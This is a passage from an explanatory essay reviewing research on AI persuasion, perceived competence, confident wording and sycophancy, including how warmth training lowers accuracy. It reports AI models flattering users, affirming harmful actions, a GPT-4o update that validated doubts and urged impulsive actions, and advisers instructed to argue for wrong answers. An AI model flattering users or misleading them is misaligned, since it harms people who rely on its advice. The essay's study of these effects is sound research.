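Emotion doesn't seem to be what was missing either. Emotional activation and anticipated regret are both emotional appeals, and both ranked in the middle of the table. None of the strategies was designed to vary the speaker's perceived character. Identity labelling is aimed at how listeners see their own character.

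Implementation intentions and commitment escalation fit Aristotle's classification poorly, because his three appeals are all ways to influence a juror's verdict. A plan to ring the friend on Saturday need not add a reason, arouse a feeling or improve anyone's view of the speaker. It sets a time to act on a decision already made. An adviser can offer that help to a user who has decided, but asking "When will you tell him?" while the user is still deciding whether to tell him treats that decision as made.

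### Which actions follow

Changing someone's opinion sometimes also changes what they do, depending on the subject and the action. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro as an advocate with a hidden goal. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

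| Subject | Opinion that the AI affected | Action that it affected | Action with no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Agreeing to sign a petition | Donating to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum between two funds | Staking a bonus on the chosen split | Asking to see a financial adviser |
| Health | Which of two supplements is preferable | None | Paying for a trial; asking to see a health adviser |

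In the finance task, anyone who believed in their chosen split had a reason to stake their bonus on it. The petition result is harder to interpret. Each participant saw a petition that matched the view they ended up with, and only signatures for the AI's side counted, so changing people's minds could have raised the count even if the AI didn't make them readier to act. The petitions, funds and supplements were also fictitious, though participants didn't know this when they chose.

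People in these studies were only asked to type their name and email address or give up part of a bonus they had just received. The researchers were paying them for their time, and the request came straight after the conversation. A 20-point rise in signatures under those conditions doesn't show that an AI could persuade someone to get vaccinated or change their diet, let alone lend £10,000. The effect would also probably be smaller than average for a campaign with few existing supporters, since supporters supplied most of the extra signatures.

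Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026) more cautiously suggests in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than the experiments imply. Conversations with AI may persuade people but be too rare to have a visible effect. If a campaign contacted a million people and one in a thousand agreed to talk to its AI for seven minutes, a 20-point effect would add 200 signatures.

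## Perceived competence and honesty

Someone who can't check an AI system's advice about an unsecured loan can still consider whether the system is likely to know about such loans and whether it would admit that this one was a bad idea. The first depends on its competence and the second on its honesty, which Aristotle called practical wisdom and virtue. Users can't observe either quality directly, so they rely on cues, but a system can show any of these cues without having the competence it suggests.

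| Cue | In the loan case | Why it may indicate competence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | "Written by an AI" or "Written by a financial planner" | Some kinds of source know more than others | The same label covers good and bad answers |
| Credential or persona | "As a certified planner, I'd say no" | People must pass exams to hold the title | One line of instructions makes a model write this |
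| Expert's style | Relates a general principle to the user's savings | Experts learn to write this way through practice | A model can copy the style and get the sums wrong |
| Confident wording | "You will definitely regret this" | People are usually surer of things they know | Training can make a model sound sure of everything |

A cue is evidence of competence only if competent speakers show it more often than incompetent ones. Suppose half the people who offer advice on loans are competent, and 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the others write like a financial planner. Of the people who write like one, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, are competent. If LLMs then help everyone write like a planner, that share falls to 50%. Readers who learned to trust the style when it was hard to produce will then trust it too much.

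### Telling people that an AI wrote the text

In most experiments on persuasion, telling people that a text comes from an AI has made little difference to how much it persuades them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to an AI advocate that used facts and evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described the advocate to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, with no significant differences between the groups, even though the "human expert" description added both a human speaker and a credential.

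The question is still open. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots have this effect "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", which implies that they are somewhat less persuasive when people perceive them as AI.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on written political messages. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans then saw one message, which was randomly labelled as the work of an "expert AI model", labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

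Support for the policies was 9.74 points higher on average after reading than before. Without a control group, this rise isn't strictly a persuasive effect, but the comparison between labels is sound because they were randomly assigned. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). The second comparison matters more for a law that requires labels on AI text, since human text would presumably stay unlabelled.

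When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who didn't believe the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (from 3.74 points less persuasion under the AI label to 0.10 more). The data are therefore compatible with the AI label having no effect or reducing the message's effect by a fifth. The gap was clearer among older participants. Since both labels included the idea of expertise, the experiment can't show whether calling an AI an expert makes it more persuasive than just calling it an AI.

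### Human labels and bad arguments

Labels had a much larger effect when people had to judge flawed reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news articles were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. Regardless of the label, all the comments had been written by people with some help from AI. They were written to argue a point rather than to give advice.

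| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 |
| Written by human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8 under every label, so the human label narrowed the gap between good and bad arguments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. Unlike the experiment on emotional wording, this one included sound arguments, and the label raised ratings only for the bad ones. People who saw either of the human-led labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, which fits the idea that they examined the comments less closely.

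The unusual ratings came from the human label. Readers rated comments labelled as AI about as strictly as unlabelled ones, so the difference doesn't seem to be prejudice against AI. The same labels hardly affected the ratings of three LLMs given the same comments.

These results are consistent with the null result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages gave evidence and contained no known errors. Nahar and colleagues also found no effect on sound comments. A label may matter mainly when the argument is weak. That would be unfortunate, because that is when readers most need to judge the argument rather than its author.

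### Why ratings change more easily than beliefs

Knowing that an AI wrote something often lowers people's opinion of the source without changing what they do with the message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but their ratings of the advice and their intention to use it did not change. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) lists two other studies in which disclosure or a standing reminder reduced trust.

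One reason is that the label supplies much of the answer when readers judge an author's competence, but when they judge whether colleges should pay athletes, they also have the message's reasons, many of which don't depend on who gives them. A user can check "You'd have £5,000 left" by subtraction, whereas "I've seen dozens of these loans go wrong" is evidence only if the speaker has seen them. A label should therefore affect how persuasive the second sentence is more than the first. AI advocates that rely on facts mostly write sentences that look like the first, even when the reader has no practical way to check them.

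An AI label can also reduce a message's persuasive effect only by as much as the message persuaded people in the first place. If a message raises support by 10 points and readers give its reasons a tenth less weight because they come from an AI, the effect falls by one point. The same readers might rate the AI's competence 10 points lower, since the size of the message's effect doesn't limit how far that rating can fall. An experiment with 500 people per group would easily detect the 10-point difference in rated competence but would probably miss the one-point difference in support.

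Doubts about honesty seem to reduce persuasion more than knowing that the speaker is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had three turns to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists, and was told not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. This makes sense because a reader who thinks a speaker is biased has grounds to suspect that it chose its facts selectively, and can then discount even true ones. Knowing that an AI wrote something gives no such grounds, because it doesn't reveal whose side the AI is on.

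### Writing like an expert

Writing advice in an expert's style can raise people's opinion of it, even if no expert is named and the content stays the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, by Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), 285 American adults each rated advice to people in four invented financial situations. An AI wrote a neutral, analytical version of each piece of advice. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in two other styles, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. One was the structured, principle-based style of a certified financial planner, and the other was the informal style of someone speaking from experience on an online forum. The advice didn't promote a cause, so this study is closer to an adviser's work than the others discussed so far.

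Separately, 100 participants saw correct labels, 92 saw none and 93 saw wrong ones. Across all three groups, participants rated the planner's style higher than the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The difference was 0.24 for whether they would trust the advice and 0.23 for whether they would follow it. Participants who saw no labels rated the planner's style higher on eight of the ten measures, with the largest difference, 0.60, for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Correct labels had little additional effect. Participants rated the AI's text 0.42 higher on both fit and overall quality when it carried a label other than "AI".

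*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), by the same researchers, evidently reports the same experiment, since the design and number of participants match. It therefore isn't independent evidence for the first paper's findings. It adds that an expert label mainly raised ratings of how much the source knew, while style affected a wider range of judgments.

No financial planner helped write the planner's version, so its better ratings show how persuasive an imitation can be. But those ratings may be partly justified, because readers found the planner's style much easier to read, and people get more use from an explanation they can follow. The comparison is also between AI text and text that people had reworked, so careful editing may account for some of the advantage. Participants reported what they would do and made no actual financial decisions.

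The 2024 survey describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which.

### When an expert badge helps

Suppose a company puts an "expert" badge on its AI adviser, and users must choose between two options, one of which is right. The figures here are hypothetical. Without the badge, users accept the advice 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. With the badge, those rates rise to 90% and 75%. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects wrong advice chooses the right one.

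If the adviser is right 70% of the time, the share of correct decisions is:

Without the badge: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 68%

With the badge: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 70.5%

The badge helps, although it makes over-reliance worse. Users now follow wrong advice in 22.5% of all decisions, up from 18%, but they also reject less of the right advice, and at this level of accuracy that matters more. If the adviser is right only half the time, the result reverses:

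Without the badge: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 60%

With the badge: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 57.5%

The badge adds 10 points when the advice is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong. If p is the adviser's accuracy, the gains and losses balance when 0.10p = 0.15(1 − p), so the badge does harm when accuracy is below 60%.

The calculation counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but following bad advice to lend £10,000 may cost far more than ignoring good advice to lend it. If following wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the break-even accuracy rises to 75%. A system's accuracy also varies by subject, so the same badge could help users who ask about savings accounts and harm those who ask about insolvency law. A company that measured only how often people accepted the advice would count the badge as a success in all these cases.

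### Sounding certain

Confident wording can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the answer they argued for was chosen.

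| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Replacing a human persuader with Claude raised accuracy by 4.4 points when the persuader was right and lowered it by 7.3 when the persuader was wrong. Given these effects, quiz takers would do better with Claude than with a human only if the persuaders were right more than about 62% of the time.

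To find out why Claude did better, Liu and colleagues counted words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used them more often than people did, and quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. In a statistical model with five features of the text, these words accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7). Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", but hedging made no detectable difference.

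This is weak evidence that confidence causes persuasion. The analysis was exploratory, nobody varied the wording at random, and a word count treats "not completely" as a sign of certainty. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 used words expressing certainty even more often than Claude but was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

The contests with debaters and canvassers suggest that the cause was instead the amount of information the AI supplied. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. If sounding certain had been the main cause, the AI should have kept some of that lead, unless the shorter replies also had less room for confident words.

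Confident wording also matters in AI advisers that haven't been told to persuade anyone, because they use it anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that merely leaves out "probably" sounds sure. Training encourages this, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that LLMs systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

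The obvious remedy is for the system to write "I'm not sure, but..." when it is uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues studied how such phrases affect reliance and trust in a 2024 experiment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* cites their work in arguing that accurate expressions of uncertainty could help users decide when to rely on a system. Accuracy matters because a hedge that only makes people accept less advice isn't an improvement in itself.

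Suppose again that people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the adviser says "I'm not sure", some people check the answer, so overall they accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On questions where the adviser is right 60% of the time, the hedge raises correct decisions from 64% to 70%. On questions where it is right 95% of the time, the same hedge lowers them from 78% to 70%. An adviser that hedges everything therefore loses much of its value on the questions it answers most reliably, and users can no longer tell which answers to check.

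A permanent notice asking users to verify answers applies to every answer, right or wrong, but it may still help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites a classroom study in which such a notice reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect guidance. The same paper warns that a more precise method, highlighting the uncertain words in a reply, can confuse people. The highlighting shows how uncertain the model's choice of word was, but readers may think it shows how likely the claim is to be false.

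### Assistants that were always wrong

A record of being right is better evidence of competence than a label, a style or a tone of voice, provided that users find out when the adviser was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such a record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with what the researchers called "an advisor". In the first three experiments, this was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

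The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
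| 3 | The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser that had misled them, but for those who got none, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is within the range of chance. The third experiment is the most troubling because participants began the last conversation about 95% confident in a correct answer, and more than four in ten of those without feedback gave it up.

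The 61% switching rate in the first experiment is less alarming than it looks, because participants had so little confidence in their answers that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance. People who know nothing about the question may also follow an adviser they doubt because they have no better guide.

In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the assigned option. Hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. A hint gives no reasons, so its influence depends entirely on what people think of the source. The conversations added explanations, which persuaded people even when they supported a false answer.

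People trusted the AI from the start. In a fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and human persuaders, participants who disagreed with their persuader in the first conversation adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. The researchers hadn't told them which they were talking to, but 94% of those talking to the AI identified it correctly. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if all its earlier answers had been right and 55% if half had been wrong. For human persuaders the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human persuaders who were assigned the right answer often explained it badly, so they got little credit for it.

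Participants could tell when an adviser was unreliable, but their decisions often didn't reflect this. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most followed it on the last question. In the second, without feedback, they correctly judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but followed both equally often. Ratings had also changed more easily than beliefs in the label experiments. A company that uses ratings to check whether users can spot an unreliable system could therefore wrongly conclude that they won't follow its advice.

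Other evidence suggests that people can learn some caution. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question. After quiz takers resisted one of Claude's wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The quiz takers were paid for correct answers. The people advised by GPT-4.5 were mostly students who earned nothing extra for being right and typically spent a minute or two on each conversation. Higher stakes may make people more careful, though knowledge of the subject may not. Across the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were.

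Outside an experiment, feedback on advice is often late or ambiguous. A user who lends a friend £10,000 on an AI's advice may wait two years to find out whether the friend can repay it. Even a default wouldn't prove that the advice was bad, since a loan with a 90% chance of repayment sometimes fails.

Feedback also doesn't show why an adviser was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the always-wrong adviser, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Participants could see that it was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was incompetent or dishonest. These problems call for different precautions. If the system that discusses the loan is careless with figures, the user should check its sums. If it earns its operator a commission on lending, its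 sums may be correct, and the user needs to hear from someone who gains nothing from the loan.

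## Perceived goodwill, warmth and flattery

An adviser who gains nothing from the loan may still not care what happens to the user. Goodwill, the last of the three qualities in Aristotle's account of character, means wanting what is good for the listener. It is hard to say whether an AI system can want anything, but its replies can serve the user's interests or something else, such as winning the user's approval, and users form an impression of which they serve.

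Suppose the user has already promised the friend £10,000 and tells an old colleague about it. "I think you've made a mistake," she says. "Ring him today, before he signs the lease." She is brusque, she disagrees, and the user goes home annoyed. She has still shown more goodwill than someone who congratulated them without thinking about it. People often mistake other qualities for goodwill:

| Quality | Meaning | How it differs from goodwill |
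|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A friendly, caring and validating manner | Some companion apps' pleas at goodbye were affectionate but kept people chatting when they wanted to leave |
| Empathy | Recognising and responding to what someone feels | A swindler also needs to know what the victim is afraid of |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing or flattering beyond what the facts or fair judgment support | It pleases people whether or not it does them any good |

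One could tell goodwill from flattery by asking a system the loan question twice with the same facts, adding "I'm inclined to lend it" the first time and "I'm inclined to refuse" the second. Good advice should be much the same both times, because the user's savings haven't changed, so advice that shifts to match the user's inclination suggests flattery.

### How often AI systems take the user's side

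*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what people said they had done or planned to do. The models acted as advisers, with no instruction to persuade anyone. The researchers call this approval "social sycophancy" because it supports the person, but not necessarily what the person says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters them by contradicting them.

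| Material | Humans approved | AI models approved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature | No human figure | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean 49 percentage points. For the general requests, the researchers report a rate 48% higher than that of humans and present it as a difference from the human rate of 39%. Adding the two figures gives the 87% in the table. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) rounded the headline figure to 50% in their preprint of the same title.

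The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The percentages cover only replies with a clear verdict. For the general requests, a typical model gave a clear verdict in 885 of 3,027 cases, so the 87% doesn't mean that models approve of nearly everything people tell them. The 51% for the Reddit posts is hard to interpret alone. A model answering at random would approve of about half, so poor moral judgment could produce the same figure as flattery. Comparing the 51% with the approval rate for posts whose authors the community judged not to be at fault would help distinguish the two. The models were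 from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

### People who hear that they were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see what approval does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The researchers had set up the AI to approve or to criticise. (The preprint reported only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people.)

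The table shows how far ratings on seven-point scales differed between people who met the approving AI and people who met the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

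Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The live chat had the smallest effects, perhaps because people knew the whole history of their own quarrels, but both 95% intervals excluded zero (0.81 to 1.26 and −0.75 to −0.22). Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the approving one.

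The experiments compared approval with criticism and had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the gap arose because approval made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them doubt themselves. A neutral group would have been hard to create, because the researchers found that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some people may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical AI gave them worse advice than the approving one.

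People still trusted the approving AI more. In the live chats, they rated it 0.43 points higher for competence and 0.45 points higher for integrity, and were 0.61 points more willing to return to it. Participants often mistook its flattery for candour, describing it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" although it had only repeated their own view back to them. In the experiment with source labels, approval had more influence on people who thought the source was objective.

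Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A reply can therefore flatter by omission, for example by praising a user's £10,000 loan to a friend as generous without considering how the friend would feel about owing that much to someone he sees every week.

### When users' approval trains the model

If people prefer replies that take their side, training a model on users' ratings will tend to make it flatter them. OpenAI discovered this with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

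Developers train a model partly with reward signals, scores that determine which kinds of reply become more likely. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

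A simplified example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply about the loan scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w in the total and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as w, the weight given to approval, is below one third. At a weight of 0.2 the honest reply scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6, while at 0.5 they score 6.5 and 7.5. Giving approval enough weight therefore makes the flattering reply the preferred one, even if nobody wants a flatterer.

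The same bias can affect the tests a company runs before a release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, reports that some testers found the new model slightly "off". But the company had also run A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to different versions. The positive results persuaded the company to release a model that users' approval had already helped to train.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people notice the consequences of flattery, such as when a friend never repays a loan that the AI approved of. It will help less when they don't notice, since someone who never apologised because an AI had told them they were right may remain satisfied with it.

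### Training models to be warm

The thumbs-up signal rewarded whatever users liked. Training a model only to sound warm has a narrower aim, but it can still change the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

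The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. Both the original and the warm models answered questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The study tested only the models' answers, and no users took part.

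The originals got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors, especially when a message contained a personal remark or a mistaken belief:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
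| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes particular models and conditions, because none of the four tests shows an average rise above 8.6 points for plain questions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) of the research, most models describe the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, while a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

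*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, preprint) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, which is close to perceived goodwill. The researchers trained models to use empathetic phrases, informal language and validation. They counted text as warm if it was more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Friends say kinder things than strangers and are sometimes less frank, so a model that learns to write like a friend might pick up both habits.

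Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Shorter replies explained little of the rise in errors. In the most informative check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Instructing a model to be warm also raised errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training.

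### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied in October that the training conversations themselves cause much of the decline. Training on long, casual chats may make a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats. To test this, they trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites.

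Three of their question-answering tests also appear in the earlier study. Averaging the published changes in accuracy on those tests gives these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training without any change of tone reduced accuracy as much overall as training on warm replies. This is strong evidence that, at least in small models, the loss of accuracy after warmth training isn't all due to warmth.

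It doesn't refute the earlier study, whose cold versions lost little accuracy after training on the same kind of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that check only on larger models, with a tenth as many conversations, so retraining in general may hurt small models while warmth hurts large ones. Rewriting could also have improved the replies in other ways, such as correcting mistakes, which would have hidden some of the harm from warmth.

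The form of the questions matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for two of their three tests, which gives a model little room to soften an unwelcome answer. In the earlier study, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge also showed almost no effect of warmth on most models. On Shi and colleagues' remaining test, which had open answers, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen did worse than the versions with unchanged tone, but the warm version of DeepSeek did much better.

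Shi and colleagues then tested selective warmth. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests, and wrote two versions of each reply. One version was always warm, while the other had a tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user was pressing for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The next table shows results from an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

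| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth made all three models less honest, and all three did better with selective warmth. The training examples fit the tasks, so casual chats can't explain the drop, and the team's own data support the claim they set out to correct. The test has only 125 questions, so DeepSeek's seven-point difference between the two tones could be chance. The selective training data also contained firm replies to people who wanted agreement, so the models may have improved because they were trained to disagree rather than because they were less warm elsewhere.

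Changing the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. On a separate test, the original Llama gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for the version with selective warmth. Instructions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini kept nearly all its mathematical accuracy when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, but even with the best prompt it was sycophantic 89% of the time.

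The teams also disagree about emotional users. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users' sadness made the problem with warm models worse. In the October study, adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks raised scores on the honesty test by 5 to 24 points in all six set-ups. However, accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama sometimes responded to a distressed person's medical question by referring them to a crisis service, which looks caring but doesn't answer the question.

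### Greetings, praise and emojis

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured how 407 people in the UK responded to a warm tone, which neither study of warm training had done. Participants read about an invented city that faced flooding and about experts who recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave their decision and rating again.

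The assistant argued for one side but never told anyone what to decide. It gave everyone the same counterarguments, in one of four styles. In the warm style, it opened with a greeting and praise such as "Great question", and added emojis. In the tailored style, it said it would explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, then did so with analogies.

The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, persuaded people most. Warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence in the experts by 7.16 points, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.06. Together they did less harm than these figures suggest, because the statistical model adds 11.25 points back when both are present:

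−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

A warm, tailored assistant was therefore about 3 points less persuasive than the plain one, which is within the range of chance.

These estimates are fragile. The sample could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than those found for warmth and tailoring separately. Both effects also lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for length and readability, which had changed along with the style. It is safest to conclude that warmth and tailoring gave no advantage, since the evidence is too weak to show that they generally backfire. Participants rated the neutral assistants' warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint, so emojis may have added little.

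Style had no detectable effect on reliance, which the researchers measured as a change of decision in the direction the assistant argued for. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it afterwards, depending on the style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Every group had a conversation with the assistant, so some people might have switched without one, but such a large difference suggests that the arguments mattered. The switching isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the invented case had no right answer.

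"Great question" expresses only superficial warmth, since it compliments the person for asking without indicating whether their view is right. The assistant didn't know what participants had decided, so it couldn't have flattered their decisions, and with most participants it went on to argue against what they had just approved. Warmth that showed an understanding of what the person cared about might have a different effect.

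### New arguments and existing beliefs

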